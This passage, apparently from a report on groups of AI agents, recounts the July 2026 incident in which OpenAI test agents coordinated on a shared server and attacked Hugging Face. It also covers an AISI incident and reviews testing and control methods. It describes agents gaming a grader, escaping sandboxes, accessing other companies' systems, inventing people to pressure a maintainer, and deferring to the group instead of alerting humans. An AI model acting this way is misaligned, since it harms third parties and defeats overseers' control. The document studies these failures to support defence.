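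The trials were also short. The rewriting conflict lasted four hours, the game project lasted twelve, and each agent on Papadopoulos's software team had 30 turns. In Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, groups that had settled down became unstable again after their mix of strategies slowly drifted. A trial of a few hours cannot show whether a truce between agents holds for a month, after their users have repeated the original instructions.

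Rare failures are hard to find even in a large set of short trials. If all 120 episodes with some model had ended in a truce, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. A company whose agents get into 1,000 such conflicts a year could then expect up to 25 to end without a truce. Small groups may also be a poor guide to large ones, as the falling share of completed changes in the game project shows.

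Finally, the results apply to particular versions of a model. Shen's organisations built on Opus 4.1, for example, differed from those built on Opus 4.5. A company that upgrades its agents therefore has to test them together again, even if the new model scores the same as the old one when working alone.

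## What has happened when AI agents interacted outside planned experiments?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had set up this group, unlike the groups in Anthropic's trials.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, the "flag". From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. But they all installed software packages from the same server, where an agent could see traces of the others' activity and leave its own.

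According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this server as a message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The safeguards failed to keep the agents off the internet and out of other companies' systems.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Many records were millions of tokens long, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators warn that these agents made mistakes, some of which probably remain in the findings. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models used in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents were built on the other,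 an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. It left a note on the server asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks too.

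Within hours the group could work out the flag for any task without solving it. The agents could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they got the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this nonexistent check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about it. Their shared mistake resembles the false consensus that Reid and colleagues list among group failures, although copies of one model may also have independently drawn the same wrong conclusion from the paper.

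About ten hours after the first note, another agent with the same task found the board. The newcomer had a much larger computing budget, so the first agent gave its notes to the newcomer. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

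The agents also developed rules for working together. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to forbid a step. One agent created a personal mailbox, which no agent used. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own, and others copied it. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

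The attack grew out of the search for information about the grader. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read data on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. That afternoon a third agent gained deeper access and became one of the attack's main coordinators, assigning others to separate "lanes". Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

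### What could the group do that one agent could not?

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never observe how the grader treats that answer. In a group, one agent can submit while others wait to see what they can learn from the submission. In one case, half a dozen agents helped another prepare such an experiment, and after it submitted, the group learned a small detail of how the grader runs.

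Running these experiments could make a volunteer fail its own task. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that had little computing budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them. One volunteer promised to run an experiment, reasoning: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The volunteers had put the group's goal ahead of the one OpenAI had given them. They were often giving up less than it appears, since many believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. But other agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agents that used others' work without contributing.

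METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a very long time, would probably not have achieved some of the group's results. It also notes that the group never found the general way to cheat it was looking for, and that some of the coordination may have distracted agents more than it helped. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a swarm and separate agents found flaws at about the same cost when they searched the same code.

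A baseline run with each agent isolated on its own copy of the server would help settle the matter, but neither METR nor OpenAI reports one. It would now be difficult to arrange because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and locked its own researchers out of it.

### Did contact change the agents?

According to the company's technical report on the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this set was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, presumably because they had more time to exhaust the permitted approaches. At most about 6% of the agents in the test used the board.

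Some agents had already broken rules on their own. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task required files from the internet tried to get around the block on internet access. On 13 May, another used a stranger's exposed login credentials to look for a missing file. OpenAI does not mention help from other agents in either case. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test but gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents normally have. This reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task more than a hundredfold, so the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up each agent.

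The events of 11 July are better evidence that contact between agents mattered. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were involved in activity against Hugging Face before the first agent read data there, and over 90% were soon afterwards. The agents' training and tasks had not changed that morning, but the information they received from one another had.

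But an agent that made the same discovery alone might have attacked too. To find out why agents joined, METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classification in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
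| Credentials or infrastructure that might be useful | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all expected to learn something that could help them pass, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. This suggests that contact mostly gave willing agents an opportunity. Some also used their peers' behaviour as an excuse. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

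Contact with other agents occasionally restrained an agent. One that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet none of the agents whose records METR examined tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others reported their concerns to the board instead. These agents treated the group as an authority that could approve their actions, whereas a corrigible agent would have stopped and waited for a human.

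The agents' willingness to cooperate may have come from earlier interactions. OpenAI trains some of its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. When it reviewed the training of the research model, it found rare cases where agents communicated through improvised channels even though the tool was switched off. Often an agent had left notes in shared storage for its own use, and another agent found them and realised that it was not alone. Training rewarded the cooperation that followed. Over one training run, serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply, although unauthorised communication as a whole did not become more frequent. OpenAI believes that the habit of teamwork generalised from the official tool to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. Nobody has tested this by training the same model without the tool.

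The attack probably required both the agents' persistence at impossible tasks and their contact with each other. Agents that gave up would have had little use for a message board, and agents with private servers could not have pooled what they found.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

The board of 8 July was not the first. The table follows OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
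|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving requests for one another on the package server during training | No response recorded |
| About 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
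| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, replaced it, and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 8 July | Made a new board on the new server | None until an alert on 19 July |

Replacing the server erased the old messages. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 that day. By 16:01 the next day, agents had found a different way to leave messages on the new server and were writing to one another again. They made two boards within hours, because the agent that started the main one did not know about the other. The agents still had a reason to look for help and a shared server through which they could find it. According to OpenAI, the agents that made the new board had also been in training while the old one existed, so they may have learned the idea there.

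Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. The people who responded to the server's failure treated it as a break-in, and their measures were reasonable for one. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication among the agents mattered.

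This supports the weaker reading of step 4 of the argument about control. OpenAI's staff needed to know that agents could affect one another through the server, and that this was dangerous enough to justify stopping the test. They could then give each agent a private view of the server without predicting what the agents would write, or even understanding their messages.

The channel also connected agents that did not run at the same time. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain control of the server. Stopping one group of agents was therefore not enough as long as later agents could read what that group had left.

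### Contact between test runs on a public website

A smaller case came to light the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that seven models attempted in a total of 122 runs. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. AISI does not name the model involved, but Anderson identifies it as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

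In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 by Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

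Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so contact between agents explains much less here than in the attack on Hugging Face. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the misbehaviour, because other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

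But even slight contact between agents can make a test misleading. A tester who repeats a challenge 43 times to estimate how often a model misbehaves usually assumes that the runs are independent. If one agent leaves accounts behind and later agents use them, one unusual run can lead to misbehaviour in several others. The figure of 9 in 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour on its own.

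Contact on a public website does not always have much effect. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that attempts to spread ideas mostly failed. The agents on OpenAI's server and in AISI's test shared a problem and had something useful to exchange, which may be why they responded so readily. Harmless contact between agents may also be common but go unreported, so these incidents cannot show how often contact leads to harm.

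### Anderson's four lessons

Anderson draws four lessons from the two incidents and an earlier espionage case. METR's findings support some of his claims and complicate others, though his essay came out the same day and does not use them.

The best-supported lesson is that safety does not always carry over from single agents to groups, although three incidents are too few to show that this failure is common. In the espionage case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided their campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise the tasks as parts of one campaign. This illustrates Spera's point that harmless abilities can combine into a harmful one, although here people had designed the combination. The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear example because many of the agents were already trying to cheat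 when they met, so they were not safe individually.

The second lesson is the warning that copies of one model may all misbehave at once. The rush to join the attack on 11 July fits this, although it is unclear how much of it came from shared habits and how much from the influence of the board. Anderson infers that the model monitoring a group should differ from the models in it and preferably come from another developer.

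METR's difficulties give this advice some support. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed a case in which an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, built on the same model, suggested that even the first account might be too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying. METR did not compare them with a reviewer built on another model, which might have made the same mistake. Anderson also suggests that all the agents inside an AI company might one day turn against it at once, but this is conjecture.

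Anderson's third lesson is that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. This is largely conjecture, and he calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed. He gives three reasons:

- **Formation.** Agents whose goals exceed their own resources have more reason to seek partners.
- **Drift.** If some members acquire more ambitious goals, they will try harder to win over the rest.
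- **Selection.** Groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to shut them down.

The first reason fits the finding that agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board, except that their goal, passing a test, was hard to reach rather than ambitious. This final goal did not drift, but the means of pursuing it became far more ambitious within three days, from a request for ideas about one program to an attack on a company.

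As an example of selection, Anderson says that the agents re-established their board after OpenAI had cleared the first one "without detecting it". But according to OpenAI, responders had identified the first board on 27 June. The second board was also made by new agents starting a new test, not by survivors of the old group. If anything persisted, it was probably a habit from training rather than a goal the group had kept.

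Lastly, training against one kind of failure can encourage another. Training agents to cooperate may lead them to collude, and training them to compete may lead to conflict. OpenAI's explanation of the message board supports the point about cooperation, and the cartels and threats in Vending Bench Arena support the point about competition. Anderson also expects that agents rewarded for their individual contribution to a group would hide their work or claim credit for others' work, but he cites no case of this.

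Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce in Anthropic's trial with incompatible tasks, yet the same model took most of the unauthorised actions at AISI. Success on one test of cooperation is therefore not enough to show that a model will behave well elsewhere. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models for teamwork much as OpenAI does. If it does not, unauthorised cooperation may arise from more general training to complete difficult tasks, which he would find more worrying.

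## How far can the behaviour of a group of agents be predicted, tested and explained?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face surprised the people testing them. With better tests, OpenAI might have foreseen the attack. But Conway's Game of Life shows why there is no general method for answering some questions about a group, even for someone who knows every rule the group follows.

Although the game's rules are simple, Conway proved that no method can predict the eventual fate of every starting pattern. His proof shows how to build a computer on the grid. A pattern called a glider gun sends out a glider every 30 steps, and a stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Collisions between gliders can act as a computer's switches. For any program, one can therefore lay out a pattern that runs it and brings a particular cell to life only if the program finishes.

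Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will finish. Suppose a program called Forecast always answered this question correctly. A programmer could write a program called Contrary that runs Forecast on Contrary itself, then runs forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "never finishes". Forecast is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Nor can a method that tells for every pattern whether the particular cell will ever come to life, because it would also answer Turing's question. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable.

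Despite this proof, operators can still answer many questions about what a system will do. People have worked out what eventually happens to many particular patterns, such as the R pentomino. A question about a fixed number of steps can always be answered. To find out whether the cell comes to life within 10,000 steps, one can run the pattern for 10,000 steps. The proof also requires an unlimited grid. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, every pattern eventually starts to repeat itself, although there are about 10¹²⁰ possible states. Real computers have limited memory, and operators mostly want to know about the next day or month, so the amount of computation is usually the more serious obstacle. Simulating a month of work by language-model agents takes about as many calls to the model as the real month would.

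Small differences in starting conditions limit forecasts even over short periods. When agents chose between two servers on the basis of a daily bulletin, groups that started with 50% and 51% on server A were 40 percentage points apart a week later. If an error doubles every day, a forecast based on a share measured to within one point can be off by more than 50 points after six days. Measuring the share a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten days.

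A small change in wording may alter how a group of language-model agents behaves. Reid and colleagues warn that rephrasing an agent's instructions, or giving it one more tool, in effect creates a different agent. They advise testers to try several wordings with the same meaning and see whether the group's behaviour changes.

### Averages and bounds

Average behaviour over several days can be easier to forecast than behaviour on any single day. In the server example, the two groups averaged 58% and 63% of their agents on server A over the nine days, much closer together than their shares on the seventh day.

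The payoffs in that example also limit server A's share of the agents. Server A's advantage is greatest when 37.5% of the agents are on it, and 93.5% of the group then picks it for the next day. This is the highest share these choices can produce, and the day after, the share falls to its lowest possible value, about 3%. From the second day on, a large group therefore stays between 3% and 94%, wherever it started. An operator who gives server A room for 94% of the agents and server B room for 97% will not run out of capacity, even without forecasting any particular day.

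Physicists calculate averages for large populations with the mean-field method. They assume that each agent responds only to the group's average, so they don't have to track how each agent affects every other. They then look for an average that leads the agents to produce the same average again. Suppose many agents share a search tool that slows down when it is busy. If a share m of them used it in the past hour, each uses it in the next hour with probability 0.8 − 0.6m. The average stays the same only if m = 0.8 − 0.6m, which gives m = 0.5. If nobody uses the tool at first, the hourly share goes from 0 to 80, 32, 61, 44 and 54%, and settles near 50%.

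Nobody can predict which agents will use the tool in a given hour, but the chance variations largely cancel. The share typically differs from 50% by about 6 points in a group of 100 and by 0.6 points in a group of 10,000. The variations cancel like this only if the agents choose independently once they know the average, so mistakes would not cancel if 10,000 copies of one model all misread the same notice.

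The method can also give more than one answer, depending on where the group starts. Suppose that in each round every agent looks at three random others and uses a new file format if at least two of them do. If a share m of the agents use the format in one round, the method predicts a share of 3m² − 2m³ in the next, which leaves the share unchanged at 0, 50 and 100%. A group that starts at 45% falls to 43%, 39% and 34% over the next three rounds, and after eight rounds fewer than one agent in a thousand uses the format. If the group starts at 55%, nearly everyone ends up using it. The calculation finds the tipping point exactly, but it can't predict which way a group that starts at 50% will go, because that depends on chance even with 10,000 members.

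### Simulating the group before release

Nobody has equations like these for language-model agents, so testers run the agents in a simulation. According to Reid and colleagues, the simulation has to include the environment that the agents observe and change, their communication channels and shared databases, and the controls meant to restrain them. The agents should have the same models, instructions and tools as in real use. Testers run the simulation many times because the outcome depends partly on chance. They can also add agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, disable a tool, or make one agent malfunction.

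In one example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads one figure, and the purchasing, production and shipping agents act on the mistake. Testers would introduce this error deliberately and measure how much it costs in materials, overtime and transport.

The result is a failure rate for the simulated conditions. Real tasks last longer, involve more tools and contain messier information, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trusted. If 2% of simulated runs fail, a factor of three means planning for 6%. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't help with a failure that never occurred in the simulation, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero. The factor may also be far too small, since the change of set-up that OpenAI tried after the Hugging Face incident altered its models'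 behaviour more than a hundredfold.

### Separating contact from individual errors

Testers can measure how much contact between agents adds to a group's errors by comparing the group with the same agents working alone. Suppose a company has three agents check each invoice and decide by majority vote, and wants to know whether they should discuss the invoice first. The table shows invented results for a test that would separate errors caused by contact from errors with other causes.

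| What the testers do | Error rate | What causes the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test each agent alone | 10% | One agent's mistakes |
| Calculate the majority vote as if mistakes were unrelated | 2.8% | Individual mistakes that happen to coincide |
| Let the agents vote on 1,000 invoices without contact | 7% | The above, plus correlated behaviour |
| Let them discuss the same invoices, then vote | 12% | The above, plus contact |

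The second figure, 2.8%, is the chance that at least two of three agents are wrong if their errors are independent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The group's error rate of 12% is 9.2 percentage points higher. Copies of the same model tend to get the same invoices wrong, which accounts for 4.2 of those points and would happen without any contact between the agents. Discussion adds the other 5. Someone who compared the 12% only with the 2.8% would attribute the whole difference to discussion. Someone who compared it with a single agent's 10% might conclude that neither effect was important.

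The number of invoices matters too. With 1,000 invoices, the 95% confidence interval for the harm from discussion is about 2.4 to 7.6 points. With 100, it would be −3 to 13, so the company could not tell whether discussion does any harm.

A baseline of isolated agents shows the effect of contact only if everything else stays the same. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, for instance, the separate agents also had less code to search. Such a baseline can show that discussion causes errors, but not which messages cause them.

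### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of a group's behaviour, testers can remove one link, agent or rule and run the group again. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Agentic Microphysics* because people who only observe a large group see the effects of many causes at once.

One experiment studied herding, where agents make the same choices because others have made them. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and endorsed the ones they liked. The researchers shuffled the order each time and either hid the number of earlier likes, showed the real number, or showed an invented one. The agents chose almost exclusively from the top few items, however popular the items further down seemed. Among the top items, they preferred those with likes, but many likes had no more effect than a few.

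Position in the feed therefore mattered more than other agents' likes. Most websites don't shuffle their feeds for every visitor. If all the agents saw the same order, they would pick the same items, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they were imitating one another. The site's owner could make their choices more varied by shuffling the feed, whereas hiding the likes would do little.

Testing links by removing one at a time fails when two links can replace each other. If a false sales figure reaches an accounting agent both by email and through a shared spreadsheet, cutting only one link changes nothing, so both look harmless. Ten agents that can all write to one another have 90 links, counting each direction separately. Testing each link takes 90 trials, testing every pair takes another 4,005, and there are about 10²⁷ combinations in all. Agents may also create new links, as they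 did on OpenAI's replacement server.

Testers can also change the size of the group. Riedl (2025) did this with a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's numbers or know how many agents are playing. If the total is 20 too low and ten agents each add 5, it becomes 30 too high, so a group whose members all react alike keeps overshooting.

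Riedl ran 7,150 of these games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in groups of 3 to 15. Each additional member reduced the odds of winning by about 8%. If a group of three won 90% of its games, this trend would give a group of 15 a 77% chance of winning. But the difficulty may not rise steadily with group size. Riedl used groups of ten for the main experiments because that size appeared to be the hardest, whereas a steady rise would make groups of 15 the hardest. Making the agents' answers more random improved the odds, presumably because the agents then reacted less alike.

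Varying the mix of models thoroughly is harder. Ten agents chosen from five models can form 1,001 different mixes, even before anyone decides which agent does which job. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams. Reid and colleagues suggest a check that takes less work, which is to give every agent the same unfamiliar cases and look for ones they all get wrong. This can reveal weaknesses the models share, but not behaviours that conflict when the models work together.

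### Does the group carry information that no member has?

Riedl also looked for signs of coordination in the records of the games. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain the idea behind this method in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Information about an outcome is unique if only one agent has it, redundant if several agents have it, and synergistic if it is available only from several agents together. For example, suppose two agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and an alarm sounds if the digits differ. Someone who knows both digits can tell whether the alarm will sound, but someone who knows only one has an even chance of guessing correctly.

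One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here V is the group's error in a round, the difference between its total and the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess. The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is measured separately and added up.

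Chance patterns or the agents' separate habits could also make S look positive, so Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's pattern but destroyed any coordination between them.

In a third of the 600 games in the main experiments, the agents had only the rules. In another third, each agent also had an invented personality, and in the rest it had a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. On average, all three kinds of group showed synergy. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only in the groups with the added instruction, and there the best two of the three predicted it about as well. Riedl likens this to the mean-field picture, since the agents respond to the group's total and not to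 particular members.

All three kinds of group won about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone was linked to success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need different roles and a common goal.

The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of games. Only about 3.5% of individual games were statistically significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. A company with a single group of agents and a short record could therefore not rely on this measure to tell whether its agents were coordinating. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a part, an outcome and a time step. A full breakdown into unique, redundant and synergistic information is impractical for six or more parts.

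Riedl and Rosas propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information. By this standard, nothing emergent happened when two programs drove up the price of the book about flies, because either seller's price alone was enough to work out the next day's prices. Yet the prices rose only because each program responded to the other, so a group without synergy can still fail because of an interaction.

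### Which step caused the failure?

After a failure, developers want to know which agent made the crucial mistake and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The correction leaves earlier steps unchanged, but later steps adapt to it. If several errors meet this definition, the earliest is treated as the decisive one.

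Researchers collected 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15–30% of their initial answers. Language models did much worse. The best methods identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and the exact step where the error occurred in 14.2%.

Newer methods trace how information passes from step to step. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent retrieved a film ranking, and another compared it with a second ranking but overlooked the film in tenth place. The group then reported that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The paper's method links each step to the earlier steps it relied on, and it correctly traced the error to the comparison rather than the final answer. The table shows the method's best results.

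| Method and records | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, original records | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, original records | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, records with inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Part of the progress comes from better models. Zhang's three methods found the exact step in 18–32% of the original records when they used the model that produced Deng's best results.

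The records in the last row come from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes (*ReCast*, 2026). The original records have no such proof, since their labels rest on the experts' judgement (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

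Errors inserted into successful runs are probably much easier to find than natural failures, because the rest of the run was good enough to succeed. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tested both kinds of failure in the same multi-agent system, Magentic-One. Their method found the exact step where the error occurred in 80.9% of the runs with inserted errors but only 31.0% of the natural failures. Developers diagnosing real failures should expect results closer to the lower figure.

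The step is also harder to locate in long records. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) located it in 46.0% of the original collection's shorter records and 29.1% of its longer ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked language models directly. Claude Opus 5 was right about 51% of the time for records that averaged 9 steps and 36% for those that averaged 29. Many of the records from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions of tokens.

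Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of some models contains more information about the mistake than their answers do. A simple statistical classifier using the internal activity of a small Qwen model picked the right step in 48% of the shorter records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from learning where in a record mistakes usually occur.

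There may be no single agent or step to blame for a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, depending on how one thinks the agents should have approached the task. Zhang's definition also assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, which was not true of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the booksellers' case, every step followed its rule, and correcting one day's price would only have restarted the climb from a lower level. Preventing the failure required changing a rule, which a search for a faulty step would not have identified.

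### What testers should ask, and what developers publish

Because each of these methods misses something, Reid and colleagues recommend combining them in four stages.

| Stage | What testers do | What they should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Give the agents simplified problems of coordination and conflict | Are there early signs of trouble? |
| Sandboxed testing | Add realistic constraints but keep the system isolated | Do the earlier findings hold under these constraints? |
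| Pilot | Use the system for a few real tasks, with extra controls and supervision | Does it work only because people are watching closely? |
| Full deployment | Monitor the system in normal use | Are known failures occurring, and would anyone notice a new kind? |

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, testers should find out why before they continue. At every stage they should also check that each test measures what it is supposed to. Counting how often agents express agreement, for example, is a poor measure of coordination, because agents can agree on a mistake. If a language model searches the agents' messages for problems, testers should compare its judgements with those of people, and repeat the comparison whenever they change the agents or that model.

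The method leaves each organisation to decide which results justify moving to the next stage. It also relies on the sandbox being secure. The attack on Hugging Face showed that capable agents can already do real damage at the second stage.

Developers publish few tests of groups of agents. They usually describe a new model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that the only tests of interacting agents in these documents were the simulated market Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability in the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic published its trials of swarms, conflicts and shared decisions in a separate study. A market game shows how agents behave when they know they have rivals, and a test of ability shows what a group can do when asked. Neither would reveal whether agents meant to work alone will find one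 another and cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

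## Which ways of controlling groups of AI agents work, and who can apply them?

Tests cannot reveal everything a group of agents will do, so the people who run one also need ways to restrict or redirect it. Each of the available controls changes one of six things:

- which agents can reach one another
- how fast and how often they act
- the rules under which they exchange information and settle disputes
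- the mix of models in the group
- the training of each agent
- who has the authority to stop the whole group

Researchers have rarely compared these controls on the same group of agents, so the evidence for each comes from different experiments and incidents.

### Contact

Cutting off contact between agents works against several failures at once, including errors that spread, unauthorised teamwork, and harmless abilities that combine into a harmful one. An agent cannot mislead or recruit another agent that it has no way to affect. This method doesn't require predicting what the agents would have told one another, but it does require identifying every channel between them. Any place where one agent can create something that another can see may become a channel. After OpenAI replaced its package server in July 2026, agents created folders on the new server and used the folder names as messages,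 according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI later rebuilt its systems to prevent communication across isolated tasks. It moved its training and testing of new models offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists such communication among the things the attacking models still found.

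Isolating agents also means losing any benefits of their working together. Anthropic's swarm, for example, found many security flaws that separate agents missed, although it was also free to search more of the code. Anthropic predicts that agents that specialise and coordinate will increasingly outdo agents that search separately. If so, isolation will mean losing larger benefits.

One compromise is to route all contact through a coordinator. Ten agents that all write to one another form 45 pairs. If nine write only to the tenth, there are nine pairs, and the tenth can check each piece of work before anyone else uses it. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, errors grew much less in teams with a coordinator than in teams whose agents had no contact with one another, although the difference in failed tasks was far smaller.

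In Anthropic's game-building trial, by contrast, hierarchy made little difference. Anthropic told some swarms which kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In others, it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Neither kind of swarm made better games than swarms told only to form teams and work together.

These findings may be compatible. Kim's coordinator checked the agents' results before they became the team's answer, while Anthropic's chief executive agent had only a title and some instructions. Testing this explanation would require trying both arrangements with the same agents on the same task.

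A coordinator can also spread its mistakes to the other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic that worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

### Speed

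Limiting how often agents act can stop a feedback loop or a rush for a shared resource. In one run, Anthropic's agents sent a job queue 2.4 million requests because their programs contacted it 30 times a second. A limit of one request per agent every ten seconds would have cut this to about 8,000. The queue's owner could have imposed this limit without knowing why the agents contacted it so often, but it would not have let the system run more jobs.

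In Youssefmir and Huberman's model of agents that choose between two servers, agents that reconsider half as often can use information twice as old before they start to oscillate. Delaying their information makes oscillation more likely. An operator who wants to prevent oscillation in such a group should therefore slow the agents' decisions but keep their information up to date.

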